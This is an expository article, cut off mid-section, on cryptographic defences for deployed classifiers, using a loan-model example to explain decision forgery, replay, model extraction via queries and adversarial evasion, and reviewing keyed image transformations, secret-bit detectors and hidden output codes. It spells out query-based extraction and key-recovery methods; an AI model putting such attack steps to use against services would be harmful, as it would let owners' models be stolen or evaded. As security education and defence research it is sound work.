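# Cryptographic protection of model decisions against forgery and extraction

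## What it means to forge or extract a decision, and the cryptography involved

Companies that train machine-learning models often keep them on their own servers and let customers send inputs, such as photographs, e-mails or loan applications, over a network. The server runs the model on each input and returns an answer, often a label from a short list, such as "spam" or "not spam". A model that assigns such labels is a classifier, and its answer for one input is a decision.

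Customers who use a model through a service never hold the model itself, but they can still attack it in two ways. They can forge a decision, making it appear that the service made a decision it should not have made or never made. They can also extract the model by building a copy of it from its answers to enough well-chosen queries. Cryptographers have worked for decades on similar problems with messages, and their usual tool is a secret key, a random string of bits that some parties hold and the attacker lacks. Researchers have tried to protect models the same way by applying a *keyed transformation*, a function of the data and a secret key, to a model's input or output.

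A key can give something close to proof about the message that carries a model's decision, but usually only experimental evidence about the decision itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions. Nobody has such proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and engineers mostly adopt defences for them because they appear to work.

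### One request, from input to recipient

Take a lender whose model reads two numbers: x₁, the applicant's yearly income, and x₂, the applicant's existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. The model has weights w = (2, −3) and an offset b = −4, and it computes the score

s = w·x + b = 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 4.

If s is above zero, the label is "grant"; otherwise it is "deny". Ana earns 60,000 dollars and owes 20,000, so x = (6, 2), her score is 12 − 6 − 4 = 2, and the model grants the loan. Ben earns 50,000 and owes 30,000, so his score is 10 − 9 − 4 = −3 and the model denies the loan. The line 2x₁ − 3x₂ = 4, where the score is zero, is the *decision boundary*. A real lender would use more features and perhaps a neural network, but with two features we can work out each attack in one line of arithmetic.

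Ana's request passes through these stages:

1. Her input (6, 2) arrives at the server. Her employer or bank may have vouched for the figures by signing them with a key of its own.
2. The server may apply a keyed transformation to the input. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, put a block with a secret key directly in front of the classifier. An attacker can see what enters the block and which label comes out at the far end, and nothing in between. Only the service holds this key.
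3. The model computes its *logits*, the raw scores, one for each class. In the loan example these are s = 2 for "grant" and a fixed 0 for "deny".
4. The server picks the class with the higher logit. If it returns the class alone, Ana gets a *hard label*. Some services add a confidence value, here 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), or about 0.88.
5. The server may apply a keyed transformation to the output: swap the label for a secret code, attach a tag, encrypt the whole answer.
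6. The recipient, say the branch office that pays out the money, reads the answer and acts on it.

The key at stage 2 never has to be shared with outsiders. At stage 5 the recipient needs either the same key or its public counterpart, and a recipient who holds the same key can do everything with it that the server can. A customer with a paid account and permission to read the answers may also be copying the model, and encrypting the answers in transit does not prevent this.

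### Evasion, false records and replay

Ben can get his loan in three dishonest ways, and the lender needs a different defence against each.

The applicant can alter his input. If he moves 11,000 dollars of debt into his brother's name before he applies, the model receives (5, 1.9), computes a score of 0.3 and outputs "grant". Altering an input so that the model gives a wrong or chosen answer is called *evasion*. In image recognition, the attacker changes pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. A seal on the answer cannot reveal evasion, because the server worked as designed and the model did produce that answer for that input.

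Ben can also leave the model alone and attack the *decision record*, the message stating which model gave which output for which input. Suppose the lender's server writes "model 7, application 4112: deny". Ben could change the last word before the record reaches the branch office, or forge a whole record himself. NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning includes evasion but leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity, and forging a record is mostly an attack of the second kind. This helps the defender, because faked messages are the problem cryptographers know best how to stop.

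The remaining trick is *replay*, which means presenting a genuine, unaltered message in a context for which it was not issued. Suppose Ana gets her "grant" in March. By October her debt has doubled, and a new application would score 12 − 12 − 4 = −4, so she hands the branch the March record instead. A check on whether the lender wrote the record will pass.

### Solving for the parameters, or training an imitation

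When a service returns confidence values, an attacker can extract the loan model with three queries. Each confidence p reveals the exact score s, since s = ln(p/(1 − p)). Sending (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) returns confidences of about 0.018, 0.119 and 0.0009, which correspond to scores of −4, −2 and −7. So b = −4, the first weight is −2 + 4 = 2, and the second is −7 + 4 = −3. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) described the general attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. A logistic model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries are very likely to determine them. In tests on Amazon's prediction service, using their own models in place of a victim's, they copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

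With hard labels alone, the same three queries return "deny", "deny", "deny", from which the attacker learns very little. Tramèr and colleagues found that withholding the confidences slows the attack but doesn't stop it. By searching for the decision boundary, they still matched their targets on more than 99% of the input space, though some model types took up to 100 times as many queries. The attacker also can never learn the scale of w and b from labels, because a lender with w = (4, −6) and b = −8 would grant and deny exactly the same loans.

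The other route to a copy skips the algebra. The attacker sends the service a large pile of inputs, writes down the answers, and trains a new model on the pairs. This works on almost any kind of model, and how well it works depends on what the attacker wants from the copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three goals:

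- Task accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the *correct* label on inputs from the real task.
- Fidelity is the probability that the copy gives the *same* label as the original on inputs from some chosen distribution, mistakes included.
- *Functionally equivalent extraction* requires the same output as the original on every possible input.

Suppose the lender's model wrongly turns down a group of people who would have repaid. A copy that grants them loans has higher accuracy but lower fidelity. That copy would suit a thief who wants to open a rival lending business, but not Ben, who wants to rehearse his application in private and needs a copy that makes the same errors as the original. Extracting the true parameters would be his first step toward evasion, because he could use them to find the smallest change that would get him approved, either shedding a little over 10,000 dollars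 of debt or showing a little over 15,000 dollars more in income.

Imitation tends not to achieve full fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time. This is partly because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different weights.

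Recovering the parameters directly can produce a far more accurate copy. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used about three million queries and under an hour to copy a network with about 100,000 parameters. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵ on any input. The attack depended on knowing the network's architecture, receiving its full numerical output at high precision, and the network's use of ReLU units. These units pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, so the whole function consists of flat pieces with sharp creases between them, and the attack uses the creases to recover the weights. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge such attacks weaker against networks without that piecewise structure, and impractical at large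 scale because of the number of queries.

Even a perfect attack of this type does not recover the exact original weights, because different weights can produce the same outputs. Doubling every weight going into a ReLU neuron and halving every weight coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged, as does swapping neurons within a layer. Queries can therefore recover at most a functionally equivalent network. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that for some networks even this is hard. They constructed two-layer networks that output zero nearly everywhere, so an attacker has to find the tiny region where the output is nonzero. With 30 neurons in the hidden layer and inputs that take 256 values each, the search requires on the order of 256¹⁰ queries, about 10²⁴. These networks were built to be hard to copy, so the theorem does not show that a model trained to be useful is protected.

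### What the attacker knows

NIST sorts attackers by what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture, settings and any defences the owner has added. For the lender, this means w, b and any secret key. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only send inputs and read answers, as any customer can. *Grey-box* covers everything in between. A grey-box attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data, so anyone using the term needs to specify what the attacker knows.

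Cryptographers follow *Kerckhoffs's principle*, the rule that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak through employees, patents or careful study, and an owner can replace a leaked key far more easily than a leaked design. Taran and colleagues apply the rule to classifiers. Their grey-box attacker knows how the system works, has the training and test data, and can look up the label for any input, lacking only the key. The researchers exclude white-box attackers and concede that anyone who could read the keyed block's output could easily work out the key, so their defence also relies on a sealed server or chip.

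Extraction fits less neatly under the principle. Carlini and colleagues suggest treating the model itself as a keyed function whose key is its weights. Its inputs then correspond to plaintexts and its outputs to ciphertexts, so an attacker who chooses inputs and studies the outputs is carrying out the equivalent of a chosen-plaintext attack. Cipher designers spent decades learning to withstand this attack, but people train networks to give accurate answers, which also give the attacker information. The analogy is imperfect because a network's defender has an easier standard to meet. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken once someone can distinguish its output from random noise, whereas a network's output never looks like noise, and extraction becomes a concern only when the attacker recovers something usable.

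### The cryptographic tools

Cryptographers define security through games between an attacker and the holder of a key. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do more than negligibly better than chance. This guarantee doesn't cover anything the rules of the game leave out.

A *pseudorandom function* (PRF) is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. In the test for this, an attacker can query a box at any inputs and must guess whether it contains the function under a random key or a table of truly random values. A PRF does not hide repetition, because the same input always gives the same output. If the lender sends the PRF of the label alone, Ben sees only two codes, and he learns what both mean as soon as one customer mentions her result.

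A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a short tag that only holders of a shared secret key can compute and check. CS 161's *Message Authentication Codes (MACs)*, a chapter from a Berkeley security course, tells the game with a forger called Georgia:

1. The key holder draws a random key.
2. Georgia sends any messages she likes and receives the correct tag for each. She can choose every message in the light of the tags so far.
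3. She can also submit a message together with a tag and learn whether the pair is valid.
4. She wins if she ever gets a "yes" for a message whose tag she did not request.

Tags on "application 4111: grant" and "application 4112: deny" should therefore not help an attacker make a tag for "application 4112: grant". A PRF with long outputs can be used directly as a MAC, and a random guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. A MAC does not conceal the message. It also does not prevent replay, since resending an old message does not count as a forgery under the rule in step 4. Nor can it settle a dispute between holders of the key over who wrote a message, because the branch office could have produced a "deny" attributed to the lender.

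A *digital signature* removes that last difficulty by using two keys. The lender signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The game is the same except that the forger also has the public key. A valid signature does not show that the signed statement is true or that the model's decision was sound.

*Encryption secure against chosen plaintexts* keeps messages secret even from an attacker who can have messages of his choice encrypted. Kobeissi's *Chosen-Plaintext & Chosen-Ciphertext Attacks* defines this as a test in which the attacker submits messages, gets back either their real encryptions or random ciphertexts of the right length, and cannot tell which. The definition allows a ciphertext to reveal the length of its message. "Grant" has five letters and "deny" has four, so under a cipher that preserves length, an eavesdropper can tell the decision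 from the length of the ciphertext. This kind of encryption also does not guarantee that tampering will be detected. Many ciphers combine the message bit by bit with a secret stream, and if Ben knows that the hidden word is "deny" plus a space, he can change it to "grant" by flipping the bits where the two differ, without learning the key.

*Authenticated encryption with associated data* (AEAD) solves that problem by combining encryption with a check for tampering. McGrew's *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (2008) defines the standard interface. Encryption takes a key, a nonce, a plaintext and the *associated data*, and returns a ciphertext. Decryption takes the key, nonce, associated data and ciphertext, and returns either the plaintext or FAIL. The lender would encrypt the label and put the application number, model version and date into the associated data. These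 stay readable to anyone, but altering them makes decryption fail. AEAD does not guarantee that the sender was honest or that the label is right, and the associated data protects the branch office only if somebody there compares the application number with the file on the desk.

The *nonce* is a value that must be used only once with a given key. It need not be secret or random, so a simple counter works, but repeating a nonce can break the guarantees of the whole scheme. With a new nonce each time, two encryptions of "deny" look unrelated. A nonce does not stop replay on its own, because an old message arrives with its old nonce and still decrypts correctly. McGrew's interface explicitly leaves replay protection to the application, so a branch office that wants to pay only once per record must keep its own list of the records it has paid.

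## Secret transformations of the input

To stop Ben from planning small changes to his application that exploit the model, the lender can scramble every application with a secret key before it enters the model. An attacker usually plans such changes using the *gradient*, which is how fast the model's scores change as each number in the input rises. An attacker without the key to this transformation computes the gradient of the wrong function, so the change he plans should have little effect. Researchers have tried this mostly on image classifiers.

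### Scrambling the whole image

Taran and colleagues described the basic scheme in 2018. The owner draws a key k, applies a transformation P(x, k) to every training image x, and trains the classifier on the results. The owner later applies the same transformation, with the same key, to every customer's image. P must depend only on the key, because a grey-box attacker has the training images and could relearn anything the owner had derived from them. The key should be at least as hard to guess as the image. Each classifier should have its own key, so two self-driving cars of the same make would have different keys.

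The researchers tested the simplest P they could, a random rearrangement of all the pixels. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two collections of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits and items of clothing. The 784 pixels can be arranged in 784! ways, about 2⁶⁴¹³. This is more than the 2⁶²⁷² possible images of that size at one byte per pixel, so the key passes the guessing condition.

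They then used ordinary networks to create altered images and fed these to the protected networks. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label, raised the unprotected network's error on digits from 1% to about 100%. The protected network's error rose only from 3% to between 8.6% and 14.5%, depending on how the attack measured the size of a change. A cruder attack, which takes a single step along the gradient, raised the protected network's error to 18%. On clothing, the Carlini–Wagner attack barely changed the protected network's error from its normal 11.5%, while the single-step attack raised it from 11.2% to 27.5%.

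Those are early results on two of the easiest datasets in the field, and the method performed much worse on colour photographs. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) later tested a network trained on fully scrambled images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*. It reached 65% accuracy on clean images, against 95% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, accuracy was 10%. Scrambling the whole picture destroys the relationships between neighbouring pixels that image networks rely on.

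A permutation is also a very weak cipher, which is why P runs inside a sealed server or chip. An attacker who could read the scrambled image as it leaves P would need only two queries to recover the key, even though it has 2⁶⁴¹³ possible values. He would send one image in which each pixel's brightness equals its row number, and a second in which it equals the column number. Each position in the two outputs would then give the original row and column of the pixel that landed there.

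### The block-wise method

AprilPyone and Kiya kept the idea but scrambled only within small blocks, so that the overall layout of the picture survives. With a block size of 4, a CIFAR-10 image goes through these steps:

1. Cut the image into 64 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a block is a list of 48 numbers.
2. Use the key to seed a random number generator, and draw one rule for the 48 positions.
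3. Apply that same rule to every block.
4. Put the blocks back in their original places.
5. Train the network on images treated this way, and treat every later input alike.

They tried three kinds of rule. *Pixel shuffling* moves the 48 values to new positions inside the block. *Bit flipping* picks half of the positions and replaces each value p there with 255 − p, as in a photographic negative. The third rule also picks half of the positions, but encrypts the values there with FFX, a *format-preserving* cipher, which turns numbers into numbers of the same length. It maps each value from 0 to 255 to a number from 0 to 999, and the program then rescales the result. Since there are only 256 possible inputs, this amounts to a fixed lookup table.

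Pixel shuffling at this block size has 48! possible keys, about 1.2 × 10⁶¹ or 2²⁰³, which is far more than the 2¹²⁸ keys of a standard cipher. For the other two rules, the key selects which 24 of the 48 positions to change, so there are 48!/(24! × 24!) possible keys, about 3.2 × 10¹³ or 2⁴⁵. At block size 2, a block has 12 values and the same formula gives 924 keys, few enough to try them all quickly.

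### The 2020 measurements

In the main tests, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives AprilPyone and Kiya's figures for the share of correctly classified images that each attack caused to be misclassified. The one-pixel attack alters a few pixels, ten in these tests. NATTACK and SPSA search for effective changes by querying a model, and PGD takes 50 small steps along the gradient, using the model's actual weights.

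| Dataset and transformation | Block size | Clean accuracy (%) | One-pixel (%) | NATTACK (%) | SPSA (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | – | 95.45 | 79.90 | 99.90 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10, shuffling | 2 | 94.45 | 9.50 | 0.80 | 11.30 | 9.80 |
| CIFAR-10, shuffling | 4 | 91.84 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| CIFAR-10, shuffling | 8 | 85.12 | 3.90 | 0.00 | 3.60 | 4.00 |
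| CIFAR-10, shuffling | 16 | 76.22 | 2.80 | 0.20 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| CIFAR-10, bit flipping | 2 | 95.32 | 10.50 | 0.70 | 10.25 | 9.62 |
| CIFAR-10, bit flipping | 4 | 93.41 | 5.30 | 0.20 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
| CIFAR-10, bit flipping | 8 | 91.54 | 21.40 | 32.50 | 88.14 | 84.34 |
| CIFAR-10, bit flipping | 16 | 92.68 | 27.10 | 71.80 | 98.24 | 98.98 |
| CIFAR-10, FFX | 2 | 93.67 | 6.30 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 1.77 |
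| CIFAR-10, FFX | 4 | 92.30 | 3.90 | 2.10 | 2.45 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-10, FFX | 8 | 91.99 | 2.00 | 4.20 | 3.57 | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10, FFX | 16 | 91.38 | 3.20 | 6.30 | 6.62 | 1.60 |
| ImageNet, none | – | 73.70 | 13.30 | 97.80 | 99.60 | 100.00 |
| ImageNet, shuffling | 4 | 72.41 | 1.90 | 0.40 | 6.26 | 5.69 |
| ImageNet, bit flipping | 4 | 72.63 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 6.16 | 6.56 |
| ImageNet, FFX | 4 | 72.18 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 5.77 | 3.77 |

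Among the best results were those for FFX with block size 4, where accuracy under PGD was 91.48% on CIFAR-10 and 71.43% on ImageNet, within about a percentage point of accuracy on clean images. A network trained with a fast form of *adversarial training* (training on attacked images) kept 46.44% in the same CIFAR-10 test. This comparison favors the keyed networks, because the attacker lacked the key, whereas adversarial training has to withstand an attacker who knows everything.

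With bit flipping, having more possible keys does not guarantee better protection. As the block size increases from 4 to 8 to 16, the number of keys rises from 2⁴⁵ to 2¹⁸⁸ to 2⁷⁶³, but the success rate of PGD also rises, from under 5% to 84% to 99%.

The definition of the attacker matters even more. AprilPyone and Kiya assume that he never sees the model's output under the correct key. Their "white-box" attacker has the weights and their "black-box" attacker sends queries, but both transform the input with a key of their own. This fits a thief who has copied the weights out of a car, but not a customer of the lender, whose applications all go through the correct key and return a label he can read (unless the owner also hides the class codes). Such a customer can repeatedly adjust his input and check the label, without computing a gradient. Taran and colleagues let their attacker look up labels,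 but they left gradient-free attacks for later work. So the low figures in the table show how poorly altered images transfer from a wrong key to the right one, but the live service remains untested.

### Why the classifier and the cipher want opposite things

A classifier trained on a thousand images of horses can label a new image that resembles them, because similar inputs usually have the same label. A good cipher is designed to remove that resemblance. If two photographs differ in one pixel, their ciphertexts under a modern scheme have nothing visible in common. A network trained on such ciphertexts could memorise its training set, but it could not recognise a horse in a new encrypted image.

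Any keyed transformation that a network can learn from must therefore let some resemblance through, and for shuffling we can say exactly how much. Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, write a permutation as a matrix Q with a single 1 in each row and column, so that QᵀQ is the identity. For any two images x and y,

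‖Qx − Qy‖² = (x − y)ᵀQᵀQ(x − y) = ‖x − y‖².

Scrambling exactly preserves the distances between images and their inner products, which measure how well two images line up. Bit flipping also preserves distances, because (255 − p) − (255 − q) = −(p − q) for pixel values p and q, and squaring removes the minus sign. Older methods that use only distances, such as labelling an image by its nearest neighbours, therefore give the same answers on scrambled images as on plain ones. In a face-recognition test with 38 people, Kiya and colleagues found no loss from scrambling.

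An attacker can use the same property to win the game that defines a pseudorandom function. He sends two images that differ in one pixel and checks whether the outputs also differ in one pixel. They always do under a keyed shuffle but almost never under a random function, so two queries are enough to tell them apart.

Because the shuffle preserves distance, the key also does not remove any of the model's weak spots. The protected classifier computes f(Qx), where f is the trained network. If an image z very close to Qx fools f, then undoing the shuffle on z gives an image that is just as close to x and fools the protected classifier. An attacker who can find that image without first finding z doesn't need the key.

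Accuracy with wrong keys gives a rough measure of how much resemblance survives the transformation. Random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time. Kiya and colleagues tried 100 random wrong keys on CIFAR-10 networks with block size 4, and accuracy fell from above 92% to 20.15% for shuffling, 12.50% for bit flipping and 18.45% for FFX. Feeding the FFX network untransformed images gave 37.06%, presumably because FFX leaves half of the values unchanged. Wrong keys therefore still do better than guessing, which a real cipher would not allow.

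Their overview also compares schemes that scramble images to hide them from an untrusted server, and the same conflict appears. A scheme that shuffles whole blocks of the picture resists attempts to restore the original, but it gets the lowest rating for accuracy with neural networks. A scheme that uses a generative network keeps accuracy high but reveals more of the picture. Another scheme rates well for both resistance and accuracy, but its images are no use for training.

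The block-shuffling scheme has about 10¹⁵⁴⁷¹ possible keys for a 1024-by-768 photograph, because it can move, rotate, mirror and recolour each of the 3,072 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Its designers worry about software for solving jigsaw puzzles, which matches the colours along the edges of the blocks and doesn't need to guess a key. They make this attack harder by using smaller blocks and less colour.

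### Guessing part of a key

People who quote a figure of 2²⁰³ keys assume that an attacker tries whole keys one after another and learns nothing until he finds the right one. This is true of a good cipher, where a key with 127 of its 128 bits correct still decrypts to noise. But if a nearly correct key gives a nearly correct image, an attacker can improve his guess one step at a time.

AprilPyone and Kiya tested this against an attacker who has stolen the weights. The attacker starts with a random rule and measures the network's accuracy on a batch of 128 images. He then swaps two of the 48 positions, keeps the swap if accuracy improves, and moves on to the next pair. There are 1,128 pairs, so ten rounds take at most 11,280 trials. That was enough against bit flipping, which has 3.2 × 10¹³ possible keys. Altered images built with the resulting key succeeded 77.76% of the time, compared with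 less than 4% for randomly searched keys. Against shuffling and FFX, the success rates were only 3.70% and 3.27%.

Those last two figures come from a crude search, which tries one swap at a time and looks only at accuracy, so they don't establish how strong the defence is. In theory, a thief with the weights can do better. Shuffling a block multiplies its 48 values by a 48-by-48 matrix, so the thief could start from an arbitrary matrix and adjust its 2,304 entries by gradient descent until the network labels the public training images correctly, just as one trains a layer of a network. Taran and colleagues warned about a similar attack, in which someone replaces the secret block with a trained substitute. AprilPyone and Kiya's experiments don't include it, though they note that most earlier defences that preprocess the input failed once attackers adapted to them.

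Piecemeal guessing had already broken a keyed system called KIDS, short for Keyed Intrusion Detection System. Mrdovic and Drazenovic presented KIDS in 2010 to inspect the contents of network messages for signs of an attack. Its key is a secret set of byte values that act as delimiters. KIDS splits each message into words at those bytes, compares the words with those it learned from normal traffic, and raises an alarm when too many are unfamiliar. An intruder who doesn't know the delimiters should not be able to disguise an attack as normal traffic.

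The 256 byte values allow 2²⁵⁶ possible sets of delimiters, too many to try. In *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015), Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues showed that an attacker can instead test each byte value separately by sending KIDS specially built messages. If the byte is a delimiter, it splits the message into words found in the training data. If it isn't, the message contains a long word that was not in the training data, and KIDS's response reveals the difference. The researchers recovered the key with few queries, both when KIDS returned its anomaly score and when it returned only a verdict of normal or anomalous.

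It is less obvious how a customer would isolate one position of the key in a protected image classifier than in KIDS, because each query returns a label for the whole picture. But KIDS is the only system here that outsiders set out to break. The image defences' designers tested their own work, and they have little reason to continue after an attack fails.

### Averaging over keys, or training a substitute

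An attacker can also skip key recovery and look for a change to the input that works under many keys at once, by computing the gradient under each of several random keys and moving in the average direction. This method defeated many defences that add random noise to the input, because a noisy image still resembles the original and the gradients mostly agree. When AprilPyone and Kiya tried it with 30 keys, it succeeded 1.70% of the time against shuffling, 1.58% against bit flipping and 5.24% against FFX. Shuffling resists the attack because the gradients under different random shuffles of a block point in unrelated directions and largely cancel when averaged.

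Alternatively, an attacker who knows the method and has the training data can pick his own key and train a substitute protected network. He then hopes that images that fool the substitute will also fool the target. In 2020 this attack succeeded 5.07% of the time against shuffling, 1.49% against bit flipping and 6.41% against FFX.

Three years later, the substitute attack did far better against a version of the defence that takes less computation to build. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) wanted to give every phone or car its own keyed classifier, so that breaking one device would not help against the next. Training each classifier from scratch would take too much computation, particularly as the owner must retrain to change a key. They instead adapted a *vision transformer* that others had trained on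 some 14 million plain images, so that it could classify shuffled ones. A vision transformer is a network that reads an image as a grid of patches. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 86.57 million parameters and took 15 hours on four graphics processors. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains 1.38 million additional parameters, which took 20 hours on one processor, a third of the computing time.

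The table shows accuracy on ImageNet before and after the attack. The attacker adapted the same public transformer with a guessed key, and could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The key counts come from the factorial formula.

| Block size | Possible keys | Full fine-tuning, clean (%) | Full fine-tuning, attacked (%) | LoRA, clean (%) | LoRA, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
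| 4 | 2²⁰³ | 83.40 | 81.45 | 81.12 | 51.56 |
| 8 | 2¹¹⁸⁴ | 82.62 | 80.68 | 79.94 | 7.62 |
| 16 | 2⁶²⁵⁹ | 82.02 | 79.58 | 79.71 | 0.73 |

The fully tuned networks lost about two points and stayed close to the 85.10% that the unprotected transformer scored on clean images. The LoRA networks' accuracy collapsed, and the largest key space again had the worst result. The attacker had not even looked for a key. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA does not let the first layer fully adapt to the keyed transformation. If so, two LoRA networks with different keys would remain similar enough to share weaknesses.

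A weaker test would not have revealed this. When the researchers built altered images with the plain public transformer, without imitating the defence, the LoRA network with block size 16 still scored 78.96%. The 2018 experiments with scrambled digits used this weaker kind of test. Full fine-tuning passed both tests, which is a good result, but I would trust it only about as far as the evidence goes, which is one strong suite of attacks, run once by the defence's own designers and assuming an attacker who again could not query the target.

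### A detector with secret bits

Kaul, Babar and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026) use a secret differently in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. They leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that flags altered images. The detector uses two descriptions of each image: the features that the classifier's own network extracts, which shift a lot under attack, and a coarsened copy of the pixels, which shifts much less.

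A secret bit for each pixel controls the coarsening. The program scales the pixel's value up to a whole number and moves it to a neighbouring prime number, down if the bit is 0 and up if the bit is 1. With two decimal places, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then finds the image's neighbours under each description and compares the two neighbourhoods with a *Gromov–Wasserstein distance*, which measures how well two clouds of points match by comparing the distances within each cloud. It does this for the nearest neighbours and again for the centres of large clusters. A small classifier uses the resulting six numbers to classify the image as tampered with or not.

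On CIFAR-10 the detector was right more than 95% of the time on 12 of 13 attacks. It scored 85.7% on the other, Gaussian blur, because blurring disturbs both descriptions in much the same way. Kaul and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew everything except the secret bits. This attacker looks for an image that fools the classifier while keeping both descriptions close to those of the original, averaging over many random guesses at the bits. Detection fell to between 84% and 90% across three datasets. On CIFAR-10 the detector had been wrong about 2% of the time against ordinary PGD, so errors rose several-fold.

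Averaging over keys had almost no effect on pixel shuffling, but it works better here because the possible keys are so alike. The paper's running example uses four decimal places. The widest gap between neighbouring primes below 10,000 is 36, from 9551 to 9587, so a secret bit changes a pixel by at most 0.0036, which is less than one grey level in an ordinary image (1/255, or about 0.0039). Even an attacker who guesses every bit wrong therefore knows the coarsened image to within one grey level per pixel.

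Another result suggests that the secret contributes little to the defense. Kaul and colleagues varied the number of decimal places from three to eight, and average accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7%. At three places, a secret bit can move a pixel by up to five grey levels. At eight places, the widest prime gap is 220 in a hundred million, so the bit moves the pixel by less than a thousandth of a grey level. If the defense depended on unpredictable rounding, accuracy should drop somewhere between three and eight places. Rounding to primes did beat rounding to evenly spaced values, 94% to 62%, and the researchers credit their secret scheme for this, but the test compares ways of rounding and doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy.

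The word "provable" in the title has little to do with the key either. The main theorem says that the scores of clean and altered images differ by at least some margin, under assumptions about how the network responds to small changes. The margin is defined as zero whenever the calculated bounds overlap, and in that case the theorem guarantees no difference. The proofs also hold for any fixed choice of bits, even if the attacker knows them. A cryptographic proof would assume that the attacker doesn't know the bits and derive how much harder this makes the attack. The simplest way to measure how much the secrecy of the bits helps would be to publish them and run the adaptive attack again.

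## Secret codes for the output classes

In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) hid how the model represents its classes, without changing the input. They built on a 1990s technique that was not designed to defend against attackers.

### Error-correcting output codes

An ordinary classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Dietterich and Bakiri (1995) instead assigned each class a *codeword*, a string of bits, and trained a separate binary classifier to predict each bit. To label a new input, the program combines the predicted bits into a string and picks the class whose codeword differs from it in the fewest positions. The number of positions where two strings differ is their *Hamming distance*.

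Suppose the lender now sorts applications into four classes:

| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| grant | 1111111 |
| deny | 0000111 |
| send to a human reviewer | 0011001 |
| ask for more documents | 0101010 |

These codewords follow Dietterich and Bakiri's method for small numbers of classes, which uses every possible split of the classes into two groups. The first binary classifier separates "grant" from the other classes. The third separates "grant" and "reviewer" from "deny" and "documents".

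Ben's application should produce 0000111. If the third classifier errs, the row reads 0010111, which is at distance 1 from "deny", 3 from "grant", 3 from "reviewer" and 5 from "documents", so the model still denies the loan. If the fourth classifier errs too, the row becomes 0011111, which is at distance 2 from three different codewords, so the correct class is ambiguous. In general, a code whose closest codewords are d apart corrects ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ errors, which is one error here. Having one output per class is equivalent to using codewords with a single 1, which are only 2 apart and therefore can't correct any errors.

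This works only if the binary classifiers make different mistakes. Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) formalise this condition in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*. If random noise affects each binary classifier independently, the extra errors it causes shrink exponentially as the codewords move further apart. But if the noise is tied to a class, so that every classifier leans slightly too far towards "grant" on the same application, for example, the extra errors never vanish, however long the code. Kumoi and colleagues studied accidental noise, but an attacker who pushes an input towards one class would seem to produce this class-linked noise on purpose.

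On a task of pronouncing English text, Dietterich and Bakiri assigned the same 61-bit codewords to the classes in five random ways, and accuracy stayed between 73.3% and 73.8%, compared with 70.0% for a single decision tree. An owner can therefore assign codewords to classes at random and keep the assignment secret, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Hiding the codewords

The construction of Shi and colleagues has three settings: the number of classes N, the code length M, and a threshold r below 1/3.

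1. Toss a fair coin for every entry of a table with N rows and M columns. Each row is a class's codeword. The table is the key.
2. For each column, relabel the public training data with that column's bits and train a binary classifier on the result.
3. For each query, run all M classifiers and find the nearest codeword.
4. If it is at a distance below Mr, return its class. Otherwise abstain.

The customer sees only the class or the abstention, not the predicted bits. The attacker knows the training data and the training method but not the table. He has one particular input that the model labels correctly, such as a photograph of his own face. He wins if a small change to it makes the model return a different class, and loses if the model abstains.

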